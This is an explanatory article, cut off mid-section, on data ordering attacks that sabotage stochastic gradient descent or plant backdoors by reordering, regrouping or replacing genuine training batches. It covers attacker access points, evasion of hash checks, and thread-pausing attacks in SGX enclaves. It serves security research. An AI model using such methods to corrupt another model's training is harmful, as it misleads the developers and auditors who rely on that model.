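# Data ordering attacks on stochastic gradient descent

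## Stochastic gradient descent and the idea of attacking its data order

A data ordering attack sabotages the training of a machine-learning model by changing the order in which the model receives its training examples, or how they are grouped into small batches, without altering the examples or their labels. The attack targets stochastic gradient descent (SGD); engineers train nearly all neural networks with some variant of this method. SGD is called "stochastic" because it takes its data in random order, and the usual mathematical justification for it depends on that randomness. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attacks that work by removing this randomness.

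### How the training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called its parameters and written together as θ. An image classifier, for example, maps the pixels of a picture to a label, and θ determines which one. The loss on an example measures how wrong the model's prediction is, from close to zero when it fits the label to large when it is badly off. Training is the search for values of θ that make L(θ), the average loss over the whole training set, as small as possible.

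The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, so a short move in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Plain gradient descent repeats this move over and over. Its drawback is cost, since with a million examples an exact gradient takes a million calculations and pays for a single step. SGD is cheaper. It works through the training set in batches, small groups of examples, and takes a step after each one:

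θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇Lₖ(θₖ)

Here θₖ is the parameters before step k, Lₖ is the average loss over the k-th batch, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. Each gradient is computed at the parameters produced by the earlier steps, so the order of the batches affects the result. If the training set is divided into N batches of B examples each, N steps make one epoch, a full pass through the data. Shumailov and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 100 or 200 epochs.

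Most practical versions add momentum. The optimiser keeps a running velocity v and moves the parameters by that, instead of by the latest gradient alone:

vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ − η∇Lₖ(θₖ), θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + vₖ₊₁

The number μ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the previous velocity kept at each step. At μ = 0.9, a gradient still makes about a third of its original contribution to the velocity ten steps later (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so one unusual batch keeps affecting later updates. The attack experiments also use Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter.

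A large network can reach a low loss on the training set by memorising its examples, without learning anything of general use. Engineers therefore hold back a test set. Test accuracy is the share of these unseen examples that the model classifies correctly, and training accuracy is the share it classifies correctly in the data it trained on. With ten equally common classes, random guessing scores 10 per cent. A model with high training accuracy and poor test accuracy has overfitted, and some ordering attacks are designed to cause overfitting.

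### Why the order is random

The gradient on a batch estimates the gradient on the whole training set, and the estimate can be poor. Suppose a model has to fit a single parameter θ to four examples with the values 0, 0, 10 and 10. If the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)², its gradient is θ − x and the best θ is 5. At θ = 3, the full gradient is −2, so a step against it moves θ up, towards 5. A batch of the two zeros has a gradient of +3, which moves θ the wrong way. A batch of the two tens has a gradient of −7, which moves θ up three and a half times as far as the full gradient would. The two gradients average −2. Grouping the same four examples into two batches of one 0 and one 10 would make both gradients exactly −2 at θ = 3.

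The averaging holds in general. Say that step k uses batch number iₖ, and that each of the N batches has the same probability, 1/N, of being the one. Then, with E for the average over the random draw,

E[∇Lᵢₖ(θ)] = Σᵢ (1/N)∇Lᵢ(θ) = ∇L(θ)

The batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. As Shumailov and colleagues stress, any single batch may be far from the mean, but the errors favour no direction and tend to cancel over many steps. The only requirement is that every batch is equally likely to be drawn, whatever the current θ. Someone who picks the next batch after looking at the state of the model breaks that condition, and the errors can then all point in the same direction.

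There are two common ways to draw batches at random. In sampling with replacement, each step draws from all N batches regardless of earlier draws. The identity then holds at every step, but over an epoch some batches come up more than once and, when N is large, about 37 per cent do not come up at all, since (1 − 1/N)ᴺ tends to 1/e. The other way, which is usual in deep learning, is to draw a new random permutation for each epoch, so that every example appears exactly once. The shuffle is normally applied to individual examples, so the contents of the batches also change from epoch to epoch.

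The identity needs more care when the batch order is a permutation. Before the epoch starts, every batch is equally likely to come k-th. Once the epoch is under way, the used batches cannot be drawn again until the next epoch, and they have already changed θ. Given the earlier batches, the expected gradient at step k is the average gradient over the remaining batches, and the last batch of the epoch is fully determined.

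The randomness in SGD's data order usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same code with the same seed gives the same order every time. According to Shumailov and colleagues, people who train models rarely test or enforce the randomness that SGD assumes.

### Poisoned data and tampered order

Data poisoning is the better-known way to corrupt a model during training. The attacker adds harmful examples to the training set or alters examples already in it. One use of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of an attacker who paints a red pixel above every tank in a set of images. The model learns to associate the pixel with tanks, and afterwards classifies other objects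 under a red pixel as tanks. They also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which manipulating the labels of around 50 training examples was enough to make a model fail. Other attackers keep the labels correct and make small changes to the images, which is harder to spot but still leaves altered files behind.

Security researchers classify such attacks by what they damage. According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy. Privacy plays no part in ordering attacks. Shumailov and colleagues define the other two in their own way, which they admit departs somewhat from the rest of the literature. An integrity attack makes the trained model wrong, either in general or on chosen inputs. An availability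 attack slows training or undoes its progress. They use availability to describe the training process, while other writers may use it for the performance of the finished model. An attack that leaves a classifier permanently guessing at random is therefore an integrity attack under their definitions, though readers from the wider field might well call it an availability attack.

An ordering attack can pursue either goal using only genuine examples with correct labels, so comparing the training set with a trusted copy would not reveal it. *Accumulative poisoning attacks on realtime data*, a 2021 conference talk, points out that poisoners, by contrast, must plant their examples beforehand when the training set is fixed, and then accept whatever random order the training uses.

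Light Blue Touchpaper (2021), a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, announced the work with a hypothetical case. A company wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring model but also wants to claim that the training was fair. It gathers financial data representative of the whole population, then starts the training on ten rich men and ten poor women from that set, relying on the early bias to last through the rest of training. The post reports no measurement of this effect, and the paper leaves fairness to future work. Experiments would be needed to show whether twenty early examples can outweigh the many thousands that follow.

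Some readers doubted that the distinction between order and content matters much in practice. *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, asked whether anyone who can change the order of the data could not also change the data itself. A commenter replied with the example of an attacker who submits a small code change that sets the seed to a number of their choosing, with a note that it makes training more reproducible. This shows that an attacker could control the order without having access to the data, but not that the attack would succeed. The attacker would still have to find a seed whose order does harm, and the commenter offered none.

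The commenters also disagreed about how easy a tampered order would be to detect. The same person thought it would be nearly impossible to find afterwards, even in very detailed logs. Another replied that engineers routinely watch accuracy from batch to batch and would notice anything strange, and that simple statistics such as a batch's average pixel value ought to stay roughly constant.

This weakness comes from training on a small part of the data at a time. Gradient descent on the full training set has no order to attack, and another commenter observed that exact Bayesian learning gives the same answer whatever order the data come in. Both usually require far too much computation for a large neural network.

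### From curriculum learning to an attack

Researchers had long known that order affects what a network learns, and had mostly tried to use it to improve training. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) traces the idea back at least to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who reported in 1993 that a network learned a simple grammar successfully if it began with limited capacity and expanded gradually. Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned this conclusion six years later. Bengio and colleagues named the general strategy and defined a curriculum as a sequence of weightings of the training examples. The sequence starts with most of the weight on easy examples and ends at the distribution the model is meant to learn. Along the way, the weight of each example may only grow, and the variety of the mixture (its entropy) has to increase.

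Their cleanest test of order used a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They trained it on 200 artificial examples, with one update per example. Some inputs were irrelevant to the answer, and examples with more of these set to zero were easier. Over 500 repetitions, training from easy to hard gave a lower error on new data than training in random order, and the difference was statistically significant. Although the model was tiny and the data were artificial, the two conditions differed only in the order of the examples.

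In a second experiment, closer to modern practice, a network with three hidden layers learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small grey images. It did best when it spent the first half of its 256 epochs on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and then moved to the full range of shapes. This result is a little harder to interpret because the network had seen more examples in total than the one it was compared with, which might have explained its lead. So Bengio and colleagues trained another network on both sets of images mixed together, and its error was still significantly worse than with the curriculum.

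They suspected that a curriculum has two effects: training converges faster, and it ends at a better local minimum, meaning a setting of θ from which every small move raises the loss. An attacker can instead try to slow training, which is an availability attack, or make it end at a worse point, which is an integrity attack. Other research had also looked for helpful ways to choose or schedule data. Active learning picks the examples most worth labelling, and core-set construction looks for a small subset that can represent the whole dataset. Some work had tried anti-curricula, which put the hard examples first. Shumailov and colleagues drew on these ideas to ask which schedules would do the most damage.

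Seven researchers from Cambridge, Toronto and Edinburgh posted *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* as a preprint on 19 April 2021 and revised it that June. The peer-reviewed version appeared that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The researchers were Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov, Dmitry Kazhdan, Yiren Zhao, Nicolas Papernot, Murat Erdogdu and Ross Anderson.

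They describe three types of attack:

- Batch reordering changes the sequence of the batches and leaves the contents of each batch alone.
- Batch reshuffling regroups individual examples into new batches, using each example once per epoch.
- Batch replacement may repeat some genuine examples and omit others, and it is the type they use to plant backdoors.

Reshuffling has an effect only if it moves examples between batches, because each step uses the average over its batch, which doesn't depend on the order of the examples within it. The attack can be confused with "random reshuffling", the term optimisation papers use for the non-adversarial practice of drawing a new random permutation each epoch.

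Replacement fits the word "ordering" somewhat loosely. A commenter on the 2023 post imagined an AI system that trains on a crawl of Wikipedia, and named two checks that a careful person might run: whether the data includes every page it should, and whether it includes any page it shouldn't. Reordering and reshuffling pass both checks. Replacement passes the second but fails the first in any epoch where examples go missing. If it keeps selecting the same examples over others, it also changes how much each one counts in the training as a whole, much like the reweighting that Bengio and colleagues used to define a curriculum.

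## What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

The three types of attack need different amounts of control. Reordering batches only requires delaying some of them. Regrouping requires access to individual examples before the training software combines them into batches. Replacement also requires a way to send some examples twice and others not at all. An attacker can get this control by tampering with one of the components that carry the data to the model.

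### From the disk to the training step

In a common setup, each epoch begins with the sampler, the part of the training software that draws the order. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, it produces a list of the numbers from 1 to 50,000 in random order. The data loader takes the next few numbers and requests those examples from the operating system. The file system locates them on the disk, and the disk returns the bytes. If the dataset is too large for one machine, the request goes to a distributed store, which spans many machines. The loader usually fetches examples early and keeps them in a prefetch buffer so that the processor doesn't have to wait. It then combines a batch's examples and labels and passes them to the model.

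Shumailov and colleagues name five places where attack code could sit: the sampling software, the operating system, the disk, the manager of the distributed store, and the prefetching code.

The sampler gives an attacker the most direct control. By changing a list of indices, the attacker can put examples in any order, regroup them, repeat some or leave others out. The sampler usually comes from a machine-learning library or the team's own engineers, so an attacker might tamper with it through a contributed code change. However, the sampler handles only indices, so to put hard examples first, it would need access to their contents or a ranking from somewhere else.

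A compromised disk or operating system can't change the sampler's list, but it can return example 42 when the loader requests example 17. It has to return example 42's label too. Some datasets keep their labels in a separate file, and swapping only the images would then give the model wrongly labelled examples, which is ordinary poisoning. An attacker who controls only the disk sees blocks of bytes, so they have to know the layout of the dataset's files, and encryption by the operating system would hide the contents altogether. The disk's manufacturer or a cloud company could tamper with the disk, while whoever administers the machine controls the operating system.

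The manager of a distributed store could roughly control the order of the data, without reading any examples, by delivering some parts of the dataset early and holding others back. Outside firms are also likely to be involved. Anderson (2021) noted in slides on the attack that different departments or even different firms often control the data for large networks. The data often travel to the data centre through content delivery networks, which are groups of servers that firms use to move large files quickly.

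Examples in the prefetch buffer are often in readable form and paired with their labels, which makes them easier for an attacker to score. But an attacker with a buffer that holds ten batches can only rearrange those ten. Sorting a whole epoch would take a much bigger buffer or a hidden copy of the data. Code at the last stage, batch assembly, can regroup whatever examples it receives. Both stages usually run on the machine that does the training, so the company training the model or its cloud provider controls them. Someone who can tamper with these stages may well be able to reach the model too.

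### Three possible attackers

The black-box attacker best matches an outsider who has compromised one supplier or component. The outsider can read the data passing through it but doesn't know the model's parameters, its errors or how far training has progressed.

An insider, or an outside company that runs the training, can usually do much more. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) assumes such an attacker, with white-box access and the ability to rearrange the examples during pre-processing. The attack targets ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and stop learning if their input stays negative. It picks examples one at a time from a pool of 5,000, always taking the one whose update would leave the smallest sum of weights in a chosen layer.

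The effect was small. The researchers put 100 such examples in front of the rest of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training. Test accuracy after five epochs was 95.04 per cent, against 95.93 per cent with ordinary training. They ran each condition only once, and a prefix of 50 examples did less harm than one of 20 (95.67 against 95.39 per cent), so chance may account for part of the difference. The attack also takes a lot of computation. As written, the procedure replays all earlier choices for every candidate, so choosing 100 examples takes about 25 million updates. Saving the model after each choice would cut this to about half a million.

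A developer who wants a biased model already controls the data, the code and the model. The only obstacle is that a regulator or customer may ask to inspect the training set. The credit-scoring company imagined on Light Blue Touchpaper is an example, and Anderson described its aim as bias with deniability. Such a developer has little reason to hide the data order during training, since it owns the logs, and only has to worry about what outsiders can find later.

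Shumailov and colleagues call their attack realistic, but they name no case in which anyone has used it outside an experiment.

### Starting without the data

Shumailov and colleagues describe their black-box attacker as having no prior knowledge of the training data, which is true only at the beginning. During the first epoch, the attacker lets the batches through in their normal order, records every example, and trains a surrogate model on the same batches. From the second epoch onwards, the attacker has the whole dataset and a rough idea of which examples are hard for the target. The surrogate scores every recorded example, the attacker uses those scores to rearrange the data, and the surrogate keeps training alongside the target.

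The first epoch is therefore clean, and this attacker needs at least two passes through the data or some other way to see the examples beforehand. In the reshuffling experiments on images, the target reached its best test result in the first epoch, while the attacker was still recording.

The researchers describe this as one of the strongest threat models in the literature because the attacker starts with so little information, but the attacker has considerable control. To carry out the full attack, the attacker must read every example with its label, keep a copy or a way to fetch it again, and decide what the target receives for the rest of training. The attacker must also know enough about the task to build a surrogate that can learn it.

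The storage an attacker needs depends on the access point. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the experiments, has 50,000 training images of about 3 kilobytes each, so a full copy takes about 150 megabytes. Copying a dataset of several hundred gigabytes unnoticed would be much harder. An attacker inside the sampler doesn't need a copy if the code can request any example by its number. A list of 50,000 example numbers and their losses, at four bytes per value, takes 400 kilobytes.

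The attacker needs enough computing power to train the surrogate and to run it once more over the whole dataset in each epoch to get the scores. Shumailov and colleagues limited this computation by using small surrogates. For example, they attacked ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 main layers, using LeNet-5, a much smaller network from the 1990s, as the surrogate. The surrogates never learned the data as well as their targets did, yet black-box reshuffling did as much damage as white-box reshuffling. Access to the target generally helped more with backdoors than with reshuffling.

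An attacker needs a processor to run even a small surrogate. The controller inside a disk is far too weak to train one, so an attacker there would have to send the data elsewhere and wait for instructions. Sorting a whole epoch also delays training, because the first batch has to wait until every example has been scored. The delay might pass for normal variation with CIFAR-10 and a tiny surrogate, but rereading 200 gigabytes of data at 2 gigabytes a second would alone add 100 seconds to the start of every epoch. The attacker could hide some of this delay by scoring examples during the previous epoch, though the scores would then be slightly outdated.

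The published attacks differ in how much control they use and for how long:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access to the model | When the attacker acts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch reordering | Sequence of whole batches | Black-box | Every epoch after the first | Shumailov and colleagues |
| Batch reshuffling | Which examples share a batch | Black-box or white-box | Every epoch after the first | Shumailov and colleagues |
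| Reordering or reshuffling to delay training | Sequence or grouping | Black-box | One epoch, the tenth | Shumailov and colleagues |
| Batch replacement to plant a backdoor | Repeats some examples, omits others | Black-box or white-box | As few as ten batches, after ten normal epochs | Shumailov and colleagues |
| Ordered prefix | Which examples come first, up to 100 of them | White-box | Before training, during pre-processing | Li and colleagues |

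### Why not simply alter the data?

The important questions about an attacker are what they can change and what would get them caught. *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* expresses doubt that anyone could change the order of the data without also being able to change the data itself. It compares this to scientific misconduct, where a researcher willing to pick which data to include might just as well make up the whole experiment. That comparison is about willingness to cheat rather than ability or the risk of being caught.

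The objection holds if nobody checks the data on its way to the model. An attacker inside batch assembly could then add a trigger to the images just before training, which would be less work than reordering them. In the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, altered images also planted a more reliable backdoor than reordered genuine ones.

It fails when the attacker can't write to the data, for example when they control only the seed. A commenter on the post mentioned an attacker who reorders the links on public web pages, which changes the order in which a crawler collects them.

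If the company checks its data, whether it detects the attack depends on the kind of check. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single pixel gives a different hash. If the company collects the hashes of all the examples used in an epoch and compares them with a trusted list, any altered image will show up. Reordering and reshuffling will pass, because the set of hashes stays the same. A stricter check, in which the loader compares each example it receives with the hash of the one it requested, would also catch some ordering attacks. If the loader requested example 17 and the disk returned example 42, the check would fail even though example 42 is genuine. To avoid this check, the attacker would have to compromise the sampler or change the order after the check.

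A dishonest developer can alter the training data, but would then have to show auditors the altered set, or show them a clean one and lie about having used it. With an ordering attack, the developer can give auditors the real training set, so the objection fails here too, provided the attack works.

### Changing when the updates land

*Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attack that corrupts training without reading or changing the data. In its scenario, a customer sends a model and a dataset to an untrusted cloud service. The training runs inside an SGX enclave, a region of memory that Intel's processors protect even from the machine's operating system. Before training starts, the hardware can prove that the expected code is running on the expected data, which rules out ordinary poisoning. The attacker is the operating system, which can't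 read or change the protected memory but still controls when each thread of the program runs.

This matters because the training is asynchronous. Several threads work on different batches at once and update the same parameters without waiting for one another, which saves time. A thread may therefore apply a gradient that it calculated from older parameters:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − update(θₛ), with s < t − 1

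Usually the threads run at similar speeds and the old gradients do little harm. The operating system can make those gradients more harmful by pausing a thread for any length of time.

In the simplest version, the attacker exploits the drop in the learning rate during training. In the experiments, the rate started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epoch 150 and again at epoch 250, ending at 0.001. A thread paused near the start still has the rate of 0.1. If the attacker releases it at the end, it takes a step with a learning rate a hundred times larger than the current one and moves the model away from its solution. One such step rarely ruined ResNet-18 completely, but several in a row could reduce a model with over 90 per cent accuracy to the level of an untrained one.

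The attacker can also push the model towards a chosen label by pausing the thread when it has drawn a batch with too many examples of that label. For a single example, the gradient on the score of label j is pⱼ − 1 if j is correct and pⱼ if it isn't, where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to j. Averaged over a batch in which a share q of the examples has label j, the gradient is the mean of pⱼ minus q. The more q exceeds the mean of pⱼ, the more the update raises the label's score, and the outdated learning rate multiplies the effect.

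Such batches occur by chance. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so a batch of 64 contains 10 per cent of each on average. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues calculated that one or two batches with at least 30 per cent of a given label should appear in 200 epochs, and about six with at least 28 per cent. To recognise them, the attacker needs to know which stored images have which label. The example code for PyTorch used a constant seed, so anyone could work out the batches in advance. If the seed is secret, the operating system can mark the memory pages that hold images of the target label as missing. The processor then reports a fault each time a thread reads one, and counting the faults gives the number of those images in the batch.

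The researchers reported these results for batches an attacker could expect to find. They used three target labels and averaged over ten runs. An untampered model predicts each label about 10 per cent of the time.

| Paused threads | Batch size | Target label's share of the batch | Predictions of the target label, mean of the three labels | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
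| 1 | 32 | 40% | 32.3% | 23.1% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 64 | 30% | 32.0% | 26.4% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 128 | 20% | 15.0% | 11.1% | 17.3% |

A model that predicts one label more than a third of the time is badly biased, but it often gives answers other than the attacker's. Large batches offered some protection because their mix of labels stays closer to the average.

Another version works without an outdated learning rate. The attacker pauses many threads holding batches with the same bias, lets them all calculate gradients from the same parameters, and then releases the updates together. Each update is small, but they point in similar directions and add up. This takes far more threads, and the experiments used between 100 and 1,000 with batches in which 20 or 30 per cent of the examples had the target label.

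All these attacks have to come at the end of training, since the model recovers if normal training continues. The attacker therefore lets the other threads finish, releases the paused ones, and shuts them down as soon as they have made their updates.

*Game of Threads* tests its attack in two separate parts, never on a complete training run inside an enclave. On a real SGX machine, it shows that a malicious operating system could count the images and pause the threads, but the program there didn't train a working model. The accuracy figures come from loading a fully trained model in PyTorch, outside any enclave, and applying the harmful updates directly. The paper's public code can run the full attack under the operating system's control for the two versions that use the learning rate, but it only simulates the version with many threads.

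The attack also does more than reorder the data, since it delays gradients and brings back an old learning rate. It still counters the objection about altering the data, because the SGX prototype checked a signed hash for every image and the attack didn't depend on changing any of them.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend making the threads wait for each other at the end of every epoch, which would stop the attacks based on the learning rate. Keeping the rate on a separate server would also work, since pausing that server would pause all training. Neither measure prevents the attack with many threads. Making all threads wait after every step would leave no old gradients to exploit, but would lose the speed that leads engineers to train asynchronously.

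## Why the same data in another order gives another model

Data order matters in SGD because each step changes the parameters at which the next gradient is computed. The size of the effect depends on the learning rate and on how sharply the losses curve.

### Two batches in either order

Take two batches with average losses A(θ) and B(θ). Plain SGD, without momentum, first takes a step on A:

θ′ = θ − η∇A(θ)

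It then needs the gradient of B at θ′. If the step was short, this is close to

∇B(θ′) ≈ ∇B(θ) − η∇²B(θ)∇A(θ)

Here ∇²B is the Hessian of B, the table of its second derivatives. Each row gives the rates at which one parameter's entry in the gradient changes as each of the parameters increases. Multiplying the table by a small change in the parameters gives the resulting change in the gradient. With only one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, the curvature, which is large at the bottom of a narrow valley and close to zero on an even slope.

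LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, a preprint by an independent researcher, splits the last term into separate directions:

∇²B∇A = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·∇A)vᵢ

The vᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvectors, and λᵢ is the curvature along vᵢ. Moving along an eigenvector changes the gradient only along the same line. A step on A therefore changes B's gradient most when it follows a direction in which B's loss curves sharply. Neural networks typically have a few such directions and many that are almost flat.

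After both steps, training on A and then B has moved the parameters to

θ − η∇A − η∇B + η²∇²B∇A

with everything calculated at the starting point. In the other order, the last term is η²∇²A∇B and the rest is the same. The two results differ by

η²(∇²B∇A − ∇²A∇B)

For example, let A = ½(θ − 1)² and B = 2(θ + 1)², with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of θ = 0. The gradients are θ − 1 and 4(θ + 1).

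| Order | θ after one step | Gradient at the second step | θ after two steps | Average of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.1 | 4.4 | −0.34 | 0.88 |
| B, then A | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.26 | 0.94 |

At the start, A has gradient −1 and curvature 1, and B has gradient 4 and curvature 4. Both orders include a move of −0.1 × (−1 + 4) = −0.3. Training on A first adds 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04, and training on B first adds 0.01 × 1 × 4 = +0.04. The difference is −0.08, as in the table. The formula is exact here because the curvature of a quadratic loss is constant.

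The average loss is lowest at θ = −0.6, so training on A first worked better for this single pass. With a learning rate of 0.01, the shared move would be −0.03 and the gap 0.0008, which is under 3 per cent of the move instead of 27 per cent.

### A whole epoch

The same calculation works for N batches. Starting from θ₁, an epoch ends at

θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁)∇Lₖ(θ₁) + terms of order (Nη)³

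where the double sum covers every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Shumailov and colleagues took this expansion from Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, and labelled the η² part as the one that depends on the data order. The first sum comes out the same in any order. To first order in η, as Smith and colleagues point out, an epoch therefore equals one step of full gradient descent with a learning rate of Nη, and shuffling adds no noise at all.

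Each contribution to the order-dependent term is small, but there are N(N − 1)/2 of them, one for each pair of batches. A training set of 50,000 examples in batches of 32 has about 1.2 million pairs.

Suppose SGD takes the four examples from the start, with the values 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the loss ½(θ − x)², one at a time from θ = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1. The first-order part gives 3.8 in every order. With the zeros first, the order-dependent term adds 0.08, which gives 3.88, while the true result is 3.87. With the tens first, it subtracts 0.32, which gives 3.48, while the true result is 3.51. Higher-order terms account for the small errors. Later examples have more influence on the final model because each step partly undoes the earlier ones.

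Batch replacement can change the first sum as well as this second-order term. If the attacker sends the tens twice and leaves out the zeros, the first-order prediction goes from 3.8 to 5.8.

### What a random order does on average

The effect of a random order is the baseline for judging what a hostile order adds. Smith and colleagues calculated the average of the order-dependent term over all orders of a fixed set of batches. Every order has a reverse, in which each pair of batches appears the other way round, so the average is half the sum over both versions of every pair.

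They then used backward error analysis, a method from the numerical study of differential equations. Infinitely small gradient steps would trace a smooth path downhill, and real steps stray from that path. The method looks for a slightly different loss whose smooth path does follow the real steps. Barrett and Dherin had applied it to full-batch gradient descent in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020), where the modified loss is L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². A single step lands within an error of order η³ of the modified path, compared with η² for the original one. For SGD averaged over random orders, the modified loss is

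L(θ) + (η/4N) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ(θ)‖²

The second part is a regulariser, an extra penalty. It steers training towards parameters at which every batch has a small gradient, and so penalises differences between the batches' gradients.

Smith and colleagues tested whether this penalty is useful by adding it explicitly to the loss of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a very small learning rate. Test accuracy rose, and the best strength for the penalty was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without it. They trained without momentum and for 6,400 epochs, conditions closer to the theory than to normal practice. If the result carries over to normal training, random shuffling has some benefit of its own, which an attacker who fixes the order can remove.

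Under random shuffling, the order effects' deviations from their average cancel out over time, but the average itself leaves the penalty. LeDoux describes the effects themselves as cancelling, which is less accurate, but LeDoux's comparison of growth rates still helps explain why a deliberate order could have a much stronger effect than an unlucky one. Effects in random directions add up roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while effects in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the total grows by a factor of about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

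The mirror-image argument also applies within a single training run. If the second epoch uses the first epoch's batches in reverse, the order-dependent term over the two epochs equals its average, regardless of the order used in the first epoch. In the example with two losses, the sequences ABAB and BABA end 0.123 apart, while ABBA and BAAB end 0.037 apart. The remaining 0.037 comes from the η³ terms.

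*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a modified loss for each batch separately, Lₖ + (η/4)‖∇Lₖ‖², without averaging over shuffles. An average over shuffles doesn't describe the particular order an attacker picks. Under that order, training would follow the modified losses one after another.

### Sorting the gradients

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* includes a theorem about how much sorting can enlarge the order-dependent term for a model with one parameter. The batch gradients Xₖ are independent random draws with a positive mean μ (unrelated to momentum) and a standard deviation σ. The curvature of each batch's loss is a function g of the batch's gradient and lies between two positive numbers, m and M. The attacker sends the batches with the largest gradients first.

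The theorem compares the average of g(Xⱼ)Xₖ over all pairs in which k comes before j. In a random order, the two factors are independent, so this average lies between mμ and Mμ. In the sorted order, the earlier batch of each pair always has the larger gradient. The larger of two random draws is on average μ + Kσ, where K depends only on the shape of the distribution, so the sorted average is at least m(μ + Kσ). Sorting is certain to enlarge the term, or at least not to shrink it, if this lower limit reaches the upper limit for random order:

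m(μ + Kσ) ≥ Mμ, or σ/μ ≥ (1/K)(M/m − 1)

For normally distributed gradients, K is 1/√π, about 0.56, and the condition becomes σ/μ ≥ √π(M/m − 1).

The theorem in the 2021 preprint has K where 1/K should be, and the published version repeats the mistake. The proof and the formula for the normal case are correct in both versions. For normal gradients, the mistake makes the requirement π times too weak. If the curvature varies by a factor of two, σ must be at least 1.77 times μ, but the misprinted condition requires only 0.56 times μ.

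In this setting, when the average gradient is positive, the first-order part of the epoch moves θ down and the order-dependent term moves it back up, so a larger order-dependent term does more harm. The same happens in the example with two losses. B has the larger gradient, and putting it first left the model at −0.26 instead of −0.34, further from the best value.

The theorem proves that one term in the expansion grows on average. It does not cover the loss or accuracy of the trained model, so it does not prove what Shumailov and colleagues conclude from it, that an attacker can break learning by changing the order. If the learning rate were so high that the model overshot its target, cancelling part of the move could even help.

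The theorem's restriction to one parameter is also serious. Single numbers can be sorted from largest to smallest, but a network's gradient is a list of millions of numbers and can't be sorted this way. The attacks sort by loss instead, because maximising the order-dependent term directly would take too much computation. Shumailov and colleagues argue that large errors usually come with large gradients and correct predictions with gradients near zero, though they accept that this may not hold for every loss. Even where it holds, the loss doesn't indicate the gradient's direction. Two examples with the same high loss can have opposite gradients, and the theorem's ordering would put them at opposite ends of the epoch.

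Most real networks also violate the assumption about curvature. Their loss has many nearly flat directions, where m is close to zero and M/m is very large, and some directions in which it curves downwards.

The theorem offers a plausible reason why reordering whole batches does less damage than regrouping examples. Averaging over a random batch leaves μ unchanged but divides σ by the square root of the batch size. With batches of 128 and curvature that varies by a factor of two, the gradients of single examples would need a standard deviation about 20 times their mean. That may well happen late in training, when the mean gradient approaches zero. An attacker who groups similar examples together keeps the differences between batches large. However, the paper uses a normal distribution because each batch averages many random examples, and this justification no longer applies once the attacker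 has grouped them by loss.

### Choosing batches with a bias

The same paper makes a second argument, which starts from a standard proof that SGD converges. Suppose the gradient of L never changes by more than a constant C times the distance moved. A step on batch iₖ then gives

L(θₖ₊₁) ≤ L(θₖ) − η∇L(θₖ)·∇Lᵢₖ(θₖ) + (Cη²/2)‖∇Lᵢₖ(θₖ)‖²

Write the expected batch gradient as ∇L + b, where b is the bias in the choice of batch. Adding up t steps and rearranging gives a limit on the smallest expected value of ‖∇L‖² reached during training:

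(L(θ₁) − L*)/(ηt) + (Cη/2)G² − average of ∇L·b

L* is the lowest possible loss, and G² is the average squared length of the batch gradients. With unbiased sampling, b is zero, more steps shrink the first term, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the second. The third term contains neither η nor t. An attacker can make it large by choosing batches whose errors point against the true gradient.

If the training values are 0, 0, 10 and 10 and an attacker sends the model only the zeros, θ settles at 0 for any reasonable learning rate. The full gradient there is −5 and the batch gradient is 0, so b is 5 and the third term contributes 25, which equals the square of the full gradient that remains after training.

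This attacker is using replacement. If every batch must appear once per epoch, a bias towards zeros early on forces a bias towards tens later. At a fixed θ, the errors over an epoch sum to zero, so the third term is nonzero only because θ moves between batches. A smaller learning rate reduces that movement and so shrinks the term. For reordering and reshuffling, the second argument therefore reduces to the epoch expansion. Shumailov and colleagues claim only that the term has no obvious dependence on η or t. Like the theorem, the upper bound can't show that training fails, since the true gradient may be far below it.

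### Learning rates used in practice

All the expansions over an epoch assume that Nη is small, which Smith and colleagues themselves call an extreme approximation. Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, lists typical values for well-known models and datasets:

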